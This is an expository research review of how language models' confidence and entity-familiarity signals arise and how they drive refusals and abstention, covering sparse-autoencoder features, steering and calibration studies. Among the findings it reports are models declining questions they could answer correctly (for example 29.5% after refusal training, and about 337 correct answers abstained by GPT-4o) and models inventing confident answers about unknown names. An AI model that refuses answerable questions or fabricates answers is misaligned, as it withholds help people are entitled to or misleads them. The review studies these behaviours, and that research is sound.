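Comparisons between finished models can't isolate the effect of the training method, because developers also change the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model on identical data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, even though the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy, and its AUROC of 0.809 was no real improvement. With DPO, the AUROC fell to 0.785. The data included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, so the supervised result partly reflects direct training in judging those answers.

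Supervised fine-tuning can harm a model's confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared confidence before and after fine-tuning in 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure. The quality of the scores often changed substantially, sometimes after a single pass through the data, and the best measure after one pass was not always the best after several. These results are consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on data like the training data and only if training stops before the model overfits. But they make it unsafe to assume in practice that supervised fine-tuning preserves calibration.

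Reinforcement learning can also change the point in an answer at which confidence becomes informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) further trained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems in three ways. One version learned to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions. Another used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities at each token.

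The study measured the model's confidence before it began reasoning, based on how concentrated its probabilities for the first token were. It tested whether this measure separated problems the model could solve from those it couldn't. The study then sampled many complete solutions and compared a majority vote among all of them with a vote among the 10% with the highest average confidence. The figures are averages over four maths tests.

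| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning ranked the problems worse than chance on all four tests. The model tended to be more certain how to begin its answer on problems it went on to fail, which may reflect stock opening phrases rather than its estimate of the problem. An AUROC of 0.32 is still informative, because reversing the ranking would give 0.68. Once the solutions were complete, this version's confidence was the most useful of the four versions' for choosing between them.

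Reward-based training usually inflates a model's confidence, but that confidence can still be usable for ranking answers. The chat format also affects confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own output than when the user supplies it.

### Learning about invented people

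The base models in these experiments learned from ordinary text, in which people often discuss what they do and don't know. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models only on biographies of invented people, which contained no such discussion. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of residence. A program inserted these into templates to produce sentences such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai."

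The models were small, with 44 million parameters in the standard set-up, and the corpus typically covered 64,000 people. To check that a model had learned facts rather than memorised sentences, the researchers tested it on each person's facts in wordings not used for that person in training. They compared its loss with a "no knowledge" baseline, the loss of an ideal model that predicts from how common each attribute is, without information about any individual.

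Learning had three phases. First, the models quickly learned how common each attribute was and reached the baseline. Their performance then plateaued for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During this plateau, they developed the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the model predicts the attribute. Finally, they began to learn facts about individuals.

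The researchers also tested the models on 16,000 people who were not in the corpus. Shortly after the plateau, just as the models began to learn facts about people in the corpus, their loss on these unseen people exceeded the baseline. The models had begun to give confident wrong answers about them. Predicting from how common each attribute was would have worked better, and the models could do this before they had learned about any individual.

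Even so, the models were less confident about unfamiliar people than about people they had learned about. Their top answer had a lower probability on average, and their probabilities were more spread out. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that this difference makes hallucinations detectable to some extent. The difference cannot have come from human talk about uncertainty, because the corpus contained none.

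This is the best evidence so far that a model can develop an internal difference between known and unknown names without training on introspective text. It is much weaker evidence for calibration, since the models were clearly overconfident about unfamiliar people, possibly because the same people kept recurring in the corpus. Training would then have rarely penalised a confident guess about a new name, whereas ordinary text would have done so more often. But progressively adding people to the corpus made little difference to the results, which counts against this explanation.

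As in the counting-table example, the difference in confidence doesn't require a separate familiarity signal. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the difference would shrink if a model of fixed size had to store more people, because their names would become harder to tell apart internally.

They also found that a finished model trained on new people lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the training probably damaged the stored facts rather than the mechanism for retrieving them. If chat training introduces many new facts, it could similarly leave a model with a confidence signal that still reflects knowledge it has lost.

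### Whether hedging in ordinary text teaches the signals

Experiments with synthetic biographies show what can happen in a small model, but they don't establish how the signals arise in models trained on the web. Those models might learn about uncertainty from the many sentences in which people write "I don't know", "possibly" or "I think".

Models learn to adjust their probabilities in response to hedges in their input. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that inserting "possibly" into factual statements improved the calibration of Gemma 3 models' probabilities, in both base and chat versions. Numerical phrases such as "I'm 0% confident" had smaller and less consistent effects, perhaps because they are rarer in training text. These results don't show that hedges taught the models to estimate their own accuracy.

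*Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) trained GPT-3 to add an expression of certainty or uncertainty depending on whether the probability of its top token was above or below a threshold. The model learned this poorly, with F1 scores of 0.56 for uncertainty and 0.53 for certainty. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. However, the spread of the model's answer probabilities matched the expressions well.

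Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, found a sharper split. They trained a model with 318 million parameters entirely on Classical Chinese, the literary language of imperial China, without chat training. They then measured its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher for text the model assigns lower probability. They tested 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones and 92 real ones with an invented detail added, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying. Perplexity averaged 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones.

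The model's hedging did not follow this pattern, since it expressed ignorance in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question and only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Classical texts often use such phrases as a courtesy, as when an official writes "this foolish minister does not know" and then answers in detail. Chen and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of one training run. Seven other models without chat training, four English and three Japanese, also did not hedge significantly more often on unfamiliar questions.

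These results count against the idea that models learn to track their own ignorance by imitating human admissions of it. In the Chinese model, those admissions were if anything more common where the model knew more. But perplexity on a prompt doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't show how often the model's answers are right. It also partly reflects how familiar the wording is. A phrase about the general Huo Qubing marching from Longxi, one of the real events, occurs 40 times in the training text, while the phrases the researchers checked from invented events never occur. All eight models were small, with at most 1.6 billion parameters, and the researchers detected hedging by counting keywords.

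The Chinese corpus also still contained the hedges. A direct test would be to train two models on the same text, except that in one copy every sentence in which a writer hedges or admits ignorance is replaced with neutral text of the same length. There is no known experiment of this kind.

The comparison would need to measure at least semantic calibration on factual questions and whether the activations distinguish names the model can recall facts about from equally common names it can't. If the filtered model matched the unfiltered model on both, hedging in the training text would be unnecessary for either signal. If only calibration survived, the training loss would explain the probabilities, and human talk might explain the familiarity signal. If both disappeared, the case for an independent origin would be much weaker.

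A partial decline would be harder to interpret. A filter that removes "I don't know" would still leave "reportedly", disputed dates and articles that omit a birthplace, which all show what people don't know. A stricter filter would also remove factual content, so a model trained on the filtered text might do worse because it had learned less.

Training only on non-linguistic data would avoid the filtering problem, because protein sequences and chess games contain no hedges. The argument from cross-entropy applies just as well to a model trained this way. Nakkiran and colleagues expect weak forms of calibration even in models of continuous data that minimise the same kind of loss, but they did not test this. Finding calibration in a model trained on non-linguistic data would support the account of calibration more than the account of entity familiarity, since a chess game contains no names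 with facts attached.

Part of the test is already practical for names. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) provides 12 models with up to a billion parameters, trained only on English Wikipedia, where first-person hedging is rare. It also records which training steps mentioned each of more than 7 million entities. A researcher could match names by how often they appeared in training and check whether the model's activations still separate those it can recall from those it can't. The models answer only 7.4% of questions correctly on a standard test of facts about entities, but 66% when the subject and the answer often appear together in the training text. That should leave enough known names for the comparison.

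## Features that detect familiar names and hold back "I don't know"

A model that predicts factual text well has to treat names it can recall facts about differently from names it can't, but it could do this without a separate internal signal for familiarity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and then in Llama 3.1 8B. They found some features that activate on a name when the model can recall facts about it, and others that activate when it can't.

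### Sorting names by what the model can recall

The team took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had the model complete sentences about each one with facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

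These labels are based on the model's own answers rather than how famous a name is, so they approximate what the model has stored. They are somewhat noisy because a model can guess a song's genre without knowing the song. They also don't separate fame from recall, which usually go together.

The team then recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active on the last token of each name. A feature's separation score is the share of known names on which it fires minus the same share for unknown names. For unknown-entity features, the subtraction is reversed. To find features that separate known from unknown names across all four types, the team scored each feature on each type and ranked it by its lowest score. They excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

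The scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked for all four types were concentrated in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, the best unknown-entity feature fired on an invented player called Wilson Brown and on altered versions of famous names, including "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The best known-entity feature fired on the real versions.

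As a further check, the team ran the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of songs on which it fired | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The unknown-entity feature fired more often in all three models, as it should, but in both Gemma models it failed to fire on nearly half the songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, since songwriters often reuse titles and common phrases. Even so, these features are unreliable for classifying any single name.

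The features may instead only register how predictable a token is, since the end of a famous name is easy to predict from its beginning. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between a feature's activation and the probability of the token. These low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the features fire on fewer than 3% of tokens and so could correlate only weakly with any quantity that varies across all tokens. A comparison restricted to names would be a better test.

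### Steering a chat model with features from its base model

The Gemma autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations as it processed ordinary pretraining text. Google trained the chat version of Gemma 2 further, on data that included examples encouraging it to decline to answer. If this chat training had built its own detector for unknown names, features from the base model should have had no special effect on the chat model's refusals.

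The team asked the chat model 100 questions about unknown names and counted refusals for lack of knowledge by searching its answers for stock phrases. They then added a feature's direction to the activations at the end of the name and at the formatting tokens after the question. In the 2-billion-parameter model, adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of name, while adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced them. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when the team added the known-entity direction.

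Steering shows that a direction can cause refusals, but not that the model normally relies on it. The team therefore also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model. They took every weight matrix W that writes to the activations and subtracted the part that points along the direction d:

W_new = W − W dᵀd.

After this change, no layer could write to that direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is stronger evidence than the steering result because it comes from removing something the model produces by itself.

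The steering was also very strong, with the added direction about twice as long as the activations it was added to, and the results at that strength were erratic. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model answered "Berlin, Germany" without steering and declined to answer at moderate strengths. At one setting within the range the team used, it described him as a professional soccer player, and at the highest strengths its output was partly garbled.

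The effects were weaker in the larger models. Llama 3.1 8B already declined most questions about unknown names. Removing its unknown-entity direction reduced refusals, but adding its known-entity direction did not. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the smallest model, which is far smaller than the leading chat models.

The features also slightly affected the model's answers about its own knowledge. The team asked, "Are you sure you know the player...?" and compared the scores the model gave to "Yes" and "No". "Yes" scored higher even for names the model didn't know. Adding the unknown-entity direction to known names narrowed the gap, and adding the known-entity direction to unknown names widened it slightly.

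### How the unknown-entity direction interferes with recall

A model recalls facts about a person largely through attention heads, which move information between tokens. Early heads gather the parts of the name into its last token. Later heads copy relevant facts from there to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Ferrando and colleagues identified two of these later heads in the smaller Gemma model. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, these heads pushed the model toward words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA".

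These heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. When the team added the unknown-entity direction at the end of a name, attention to the name fell, even for names the model knew. Adding the known-entity direction raised it. The drop in attention was significantly larger than the effects of nine out of ten random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity feature outperformed nine of the random features.

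A model that only predicts text could therefore plausibly use a familiarity signal to limit its errors when an unfamiliar name resembles a famous one, as the argument from prediction error suggested. A direct test would be to remove the direction from a base model and measure whether its loss on unfamiliar names rises.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an attribution graph for a single prompt, mapping which features raised or lowered the activity of others. The graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so they tested its predictions by changing features in the original model.

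For the question about Michael Batkin's sport, the graph shows two pathways. Features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport, but a second, stronger pathway pushes it towards "I apologize". The second pathway centres on a group of "can't answer" features, which fire when an assistant lacks information or questions the premise of a request. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, which suggests that it is on by default for any question a user asks. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it, and the unfamiliar-name features also seem to come on by default whenever a name appears.

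For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "Basketball". A circuit like this only needs to detect familiarity, not ignorance, because the "can't answer" features are active by default.

The team tested the account on these two questions and on two requests to name a researcher's paper.

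| Question | Normal response | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate "unknown name" | No refusal |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Suppress "known answer" | Eventually declines |
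| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activate "known answer" | Invents an answer |

The model credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. Several of the features that had fired for Jordan also fired for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. None of the "known answer" features fired for Batson, one of the study's authors. The model apparently gave an answer for Karpathy because it recognised his name, although it couldn't correctly name a paper of his.

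Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, even though this might have been expected if those features strengthen the default. Perhaps the inhibition from Jordan's "known answer" features was too strong to overcome. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, adding the unknown-entity direction was enough to make the chat model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

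Lindsey and colleagues had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they couldn't have revealed an effect on attention like the one in Gemma. The circuit explains a few chosen examples well, and the larger samples in the Gemma experiments make it more credible.

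### What assistant training adds

In both studies, the models seem to have learned to detect familiar names during pretraining and to decline during assistant training. The Gemma features existed before chat training, and chat training apparently connected them to refusals. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the chat format activates the default refusal. Without that format, the model wrote that Batkin plays pickleball.

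If detecting unfamiliar names and saying "I don't know" are separate steps, some chat models should do the first without the second. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found this in four Polish Bielik chat models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. He asked them to identify 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 with invented names. Probes on the activations at the end of the question separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. Yet the models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 sampled answers.

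The prompt required a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals, but that can't fully explain why the Bielik models almost never declined. Google's Gemma-4-12B often declined under the same prompt. It did so in all five samples for 24 of the invented athletes and 28 of the obscure ones, compared with 7 of the famous ones.

A larger study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), tested twelve chat models from four families and collected 1,600 answers from the largest model in each. Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B never declined to answer, although probes could separate real from invented names in all three. Gemma-4-12B declined in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their occupation, but in only 3% of its answers about real cities. A readout of familiarity alone would be unlikely to produce such a large gap. Brzezinka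 interprets the gap as a separate policy of caution about biographies.

Assistant training may also use signals that come more from what people write about uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues searched an older Gemma chat model for features that differed between questions it went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong. The best feature separated them with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, that feature fires on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. A model could learn such a feature from what people write about missing information, so the case for an origin independent of such writing is stronger for the entity features than for this one.

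Even the entity features may have depended on human talk about ignorance in the training data. Finding them in a base model shows only that they formed before assistant training.

### Whether the signal follows the model's own training

Brzezinka's larger study gives some of the best evidence that the signal reflects more than how obscure a name looks. He sorted 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians into ten levels of popularity by visits to their Polish Wikipedia pages. For each model, he trained a probe to distinguish the most popular names from invented ones and checked whether the probe's score rose with popularity across all the real names.

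In Bielik-11B, the rank correlation between the score and popularity averaged 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was about 0.1 in Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, neither of which focuses on Polish. The PLLuM models allow the most useful comparison, because their developers made them by training existing models further on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in the PLLuM model built from it, and from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in its Polish descendant.

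The names were the same throughout, so how they look can't explain the increase. The increase is consistent with a signal that depends on each model's training data. But the PLLuM models had also been trained for chat, which may have contributed.

Some of the probes' success could come from spelling. A simple classifier given only the letters in each name separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of up to 0.79, while the probes on the largest models scored 0.86 to 0.93. In the earlier Bielik study, though, one comparison used only real names, and the signal separated famous people and places from obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96.

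### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

The Karpathy error suggests that a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. Brzezinka's Bielik study shows that the gap between recognition and knowledge can be large. All four models distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but they differed greatly in how often they described the famous ones correctly.

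| Bielik model | AUROC of the probe, famous against invented | Famous athletes described correctly, strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Both gradings required all five sampled answers to be right. The strict one probably undercounts, because it also marked wrong some answers that the length limit had cut short. But many of the errors were real. A model would identify an athlete correctly and then invent an achievement, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

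Brzezinka also tried to predict which famous athletes a model would describe wrongly, with inconsistent results. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the 11-billion-parameter model, but only nine of its descriptions were graded as wrong, and results for other combinations of model and grading were close to chance. Familiarity is a more useful predictor of errors when the names vary widely in popularity. In the larger study, the probe predicted Bielik-11B's errors on real names with an AUROC of 0.76, since the model is less familiar with obscure names and more often wrong about them.

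Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer an explanation for why errors about familiar names are hard to detect. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences with a fact. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the name. For example, a model might write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two often appear together in text. Other errors depended little on the name, as when a model picks a plausible city for an obscure person.

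Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error. In Llama, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 for errors unconnected to the name but only 0.69 for errors associated with it. The probability the model gave to its answer scored 0.49 on the associated errors, no better than chance. Internal confidence can therefore fail on the same errors as familiarity. They conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true.

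Part of this result follows from the category definitions. An error counts as associated if the name influenced the output as strongly as it does in correct answers. But associated errors and correct answers also had activations that looked similar at the name and at the end of the prompt, and the definitions didn't use those activations.

Associated errors made up about 16% of Llama's mistakes overall. They were more common for popular subjects, where 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were other errors. Since people probably ask about popular subjects more often, associated errors may make up a larger share of the mistakes users see.

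The same difference limits what assistant training can achieve. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions where its errors were unconnected to the name, and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those where it would have made the same kind of error, but only 28% of those where its error would have been associated with the name. It also declined 29.5% of questions it could have answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised refusals on them only to 33%. Assistant training can apparently connect refusals to unfamiliarity fairly easily, but it has much less signal to use when the name is familiar and the answer is wrong.

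An unfamiliar name doesn't guarantee a refusal either. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models 3,000 questions about invented entities, such as people, companies and places. The questions covered 15 relations, such as which country a landmark is in or who runs a company. For each relation, they used real examples to measure how well one linear formula could turn a model's activations for the subject into its activations for the answer.

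The better the formula worked, the more often the models made up an answer, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. The formula works well for a landmark's country and less well for a company's chief executive. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can easily produce a plausible country for any landmark, even one that doesn't exist, and so is less likely to decline. They tested only 15 relations and did not intervene on the models to show cause. But their explanation fits the competition in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that promote answering and features that promote refusing, with the outcome depending on the strength of both.

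The entity circuit therefore tracks whether the model has stored much about a name, not whether it can answer a particular question. That leaves open whether the tracking counts as introspection. A refusal that depends on the question would need a signal tied more closely to the answer, such as the model's confidence in the possible answers.

### A detector that barely affects refusals

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker link between detecting an unknown name and declining to answer, even though its experiments mainly used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model in which steering had worked best. The researchers asked the model 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two sets perfectly (AUROC of 1).

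Using this information to change the model's behaviour was much harder. One autoencoder feature in layer 22 fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but multiplying its activity by up to 50 did not change how often the model refused. The team also computed the difference between the average activations for invented and real names. Adding this difference to the model's activations made refusals rarer, although one would expect it to make them more common.

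To explain the failure, the team compared two directions built from the model's output weights, which determine how strongly each direction in the activations promotes each word. The refusal direction promotes words such as "No" and "cannot" over "Yes" and "The", and the detection direction promotes cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "Paris".

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it was 0.12, an angle of about 83°. Unrelated directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the two were only slightly aligned. The cosines in three other models were similar, up to 0.20. The exact value depends partly on the choice of words, because "It" counts as cautious in one direction and as compliant in the other. But the detection direction computed from average activations wasn't aligned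 with refusal either (cosine −0.06).

Both halves of the paper's title need qualifying. Detection was perfect, but the test was easy because names like Norlandia are obviously invented. The size of the name's input vector, before any processing by the model, was enough to classify 83% of the cases correctly. The signal can't be entirely superficial, though, since one attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

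Adding the word-based detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% on 100 questions about invented things, without causing any refusals on 50 questions about real things. The team then rotated this direction by 15° towards refusal and tested it on 115 new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for 30 obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for 30 subtler ones, such as a fictitious treaty. One of the 55 questions about real things counted as a false positive.

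It isn't clear whether the rotation helped. In a preliminary test on 20 invented names, the model declined to answer about 17 with the original direction and 18 with the rotated one.

Brzezinka's larger study included a steering experiment that helps explain the conflict. He computed a familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B by taking the difference between the model's average activations for famous athletes and for the rest, and he computed a refusal direction from a later layer. These two directions were also close to perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.14, but steering with the familiarity direction had a very large effect on refusals.

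| | Ferrando and colleagues | Galeone and colleagues | Brzezinka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model steered | Gemma 2 2B chat | Gemma 2 2B chat | Gemma-4-12B |
| Names | Real players, films, cities and songs, sorted by the model's answers | Real and invented things | Famous, obscure and invented athletes |
| Source of the direction | Autoencoder features from the base model | Output weights, average activations or one autoencoder feature | Average activations |
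| Place of steering | Middle layers, at the name and the end of the question | Mainly layers 20 to 25 of 26 | Layer 30, at every position |
| Size of the test | 100 questions about unknown names | 150 questions, then 115 new ones | 42 athletes in each group |
| Effect | Refusals rose to almost 100% | None, the reverse or partial, depending on the direction | Refusals rose from 24% to 100% for famous names and fell from 73% to 0% for the others |

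The results most likely differ because the teams intervened at different layers. A change in the middle layers can affect everything the model computes afterwards, including whether later attention heads retrieve facts about the name, so it can cause a refusal without pointing towards refusal words. The angle Galeone and colleagues measured concerns the direct effect on the next word. By layers 20 to 25, much of the retrieval in this model has already happened, so a familiarity signal added there has little left to influence.

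The difference in method also matters. Ferrando and colleagues used thousands of names to choose features that worked across four types. Galeone and colleagues computed their direction from only 100 questions, so it could easily have picked up other differences between the two sets. They suspect that it reflected the structure of the prompts.

Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle doesn't predict whether steering will work. In their tests, Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about an invented name, although its two directions were also nearly perpendicular. The small cosine is therefore no reason to reject the results from Gemma 2 2B. However, the failed interventions do show that a signal can be easy to read at one point in a model and still have little effect there.

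Brzezinka's result is limited because he tested only one model and one kind of name, computed the direction from the same athletes he tested it on, and steered the model throughout its answer. Random directions of the same strength never produced a refusal and mostly ruined the text, so the strength of the steering alone does not explain the effect. But the experiment shows what adding the direction can do, not what the model's own familiarity signal normally does. The best evidence on that is still the removal experiment in Gemma 2 2B, where refusals fell once the model could no longer write to the unknown-entity direction.

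A comparison between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B also supports the division between pretraining and assistant training. Galeone and colleagues found almost exactly the same angle in both, with cosines of 0.1197 and 0.1200. Chat training left the detection direction in place but changed where names fell along it. In the base model, real names fell further towards cautious openings than invented ones did, and chat training reversed this order.

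## How internal confidence decides whether a model answers or abstains

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question, so familiarity alone is a poor guide to when it should decline. Its confidence in the possible answers should be a better guide. Chat models' output probabilities contain this information, but the models might not use it when they can decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether four chat models use it.

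The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, converted 2,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA to multiple choice. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offers Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The researchers used half of the questions only to adjust the models' probabilities. For the other half, the prompts asked for a single digit, with no written reasoning. The team excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe models that abstain fairly often.

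### Confidence measured before abstaining was an option

The models first answered 1,000 questions without the option to decline. Their raw probabilities were far too high, as expected after chat training, so the researchers rescaled them with a temperature, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o. On the test questions, GPT-4o's rescaled confidence matched its accuracy fairly well and separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75.

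The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They told GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and that "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence in the first round, when it had no option to abstain, predicted which ones. The decision to abstain therefore can't have influenced that confidence measurement.

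The team compared confidence with three other possible predictors of abstention: the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched it, and its topic and wording. In a regression that included all four, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. Around the middle of the range, ten more points of confidence made GPT-4o about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain.

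The difficulty measure was the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right with the options in different orders, so for the other three models it reflects how hard the question was for a different model. Adding a model's own confidence improved the predictions for all three. Difficulty then had no significant effect in DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 80B, but it remained significant in Gemma 3 27B. This is some evidence that confidence tracks more than a question's general difficulty, although one other model's accuracy is a limited measure of that difficulty.

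The regression also gives the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues estimate this implicit threshold at about 77% for GPT-4o. The figure depends on what else is in the regression, since their coefficients for confidence alone imply 56%. Abstention also changes gradually around the threshold. GPT-4o would abstain about 73% of the time when its confidence is twenty percentage points below the threshold, and about 27% of the time when it is twenty points above.

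Confidence predicts abstention much better than the alternatives do, but it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. On a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction), the regression scored 0.11 with confidence alone and 0.14 with all predictors included. Abstaining also raised GPT-4o's accuracy only modestly, from 63.7% when it had to answer every question to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. It gave 637 right answers in the first round and 300 in the second. If its answers to the questions it still attempted stayed the same, it declined about 337 questions it had previously got right, or 60% of its abstentions.

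### Steering the model towards answering or abstaining

A correlation can't show that confidence causes abstention, so the team tested this by steering a model's activations. Steering requires access to them, so they used Gemma 3 27B. They selected 50 questions that the model had answered correctly with the abstain option available. In 25 of them, its confidence in the best answer far exceeded its probability of abstaining, and in the other 25 the two were close. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt.

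The team added this vector, or its reverse, while the model answered 500 new questions. The model abstained on 28% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The added vector's length was never more than about 6% of the activations' length, far less than in the Gemma 2 familiarity experiments, so the effect is unlikely to be due to the sheer size of the added vector.

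Steering changed how often the model answered much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. It got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93%.

A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate quantity. It multiplies the intervention's effect on that quantity by the quantity's effect on the outcome when the intervention is held constant. Kumaran and colleagues used two intermediate quantities: the shift in confidence from the abstain option to the best real answer, and any change in how likely the model was to abstain at a given level of confidence.

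One unit of steering lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82 in total. The path through the confidence shift lowered them by 0.55 (67% of the total), the path through the decision rule by 0.22 (26%), and the direct path by 0.32. These sum to more than the total because effects on log-odds aren't additive, so 67% is only a rough guide to relative importance.

### Confidence or a readiness to abstain

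The mediation result is much weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than the best real answer. The main intermediate quantity in the analysis is the change in the gap between those two probabilities. Any intervention that changes whether Gemma abstains must change that gap, even one that only makes the digit 5 less likely. The analysis would therefore have found a large "confidence" path whether or not steering affected confidence in the answers.

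The steering vector has a related problem, because its high-confidence and low-confidence groups differed in how likely the model was to abstain as well as in confidence. In the high-confidence group, the model's average probability was 64% for its best answer and 12% for the abstain option. In the low-confidence group, these averages were 29% and 27%.

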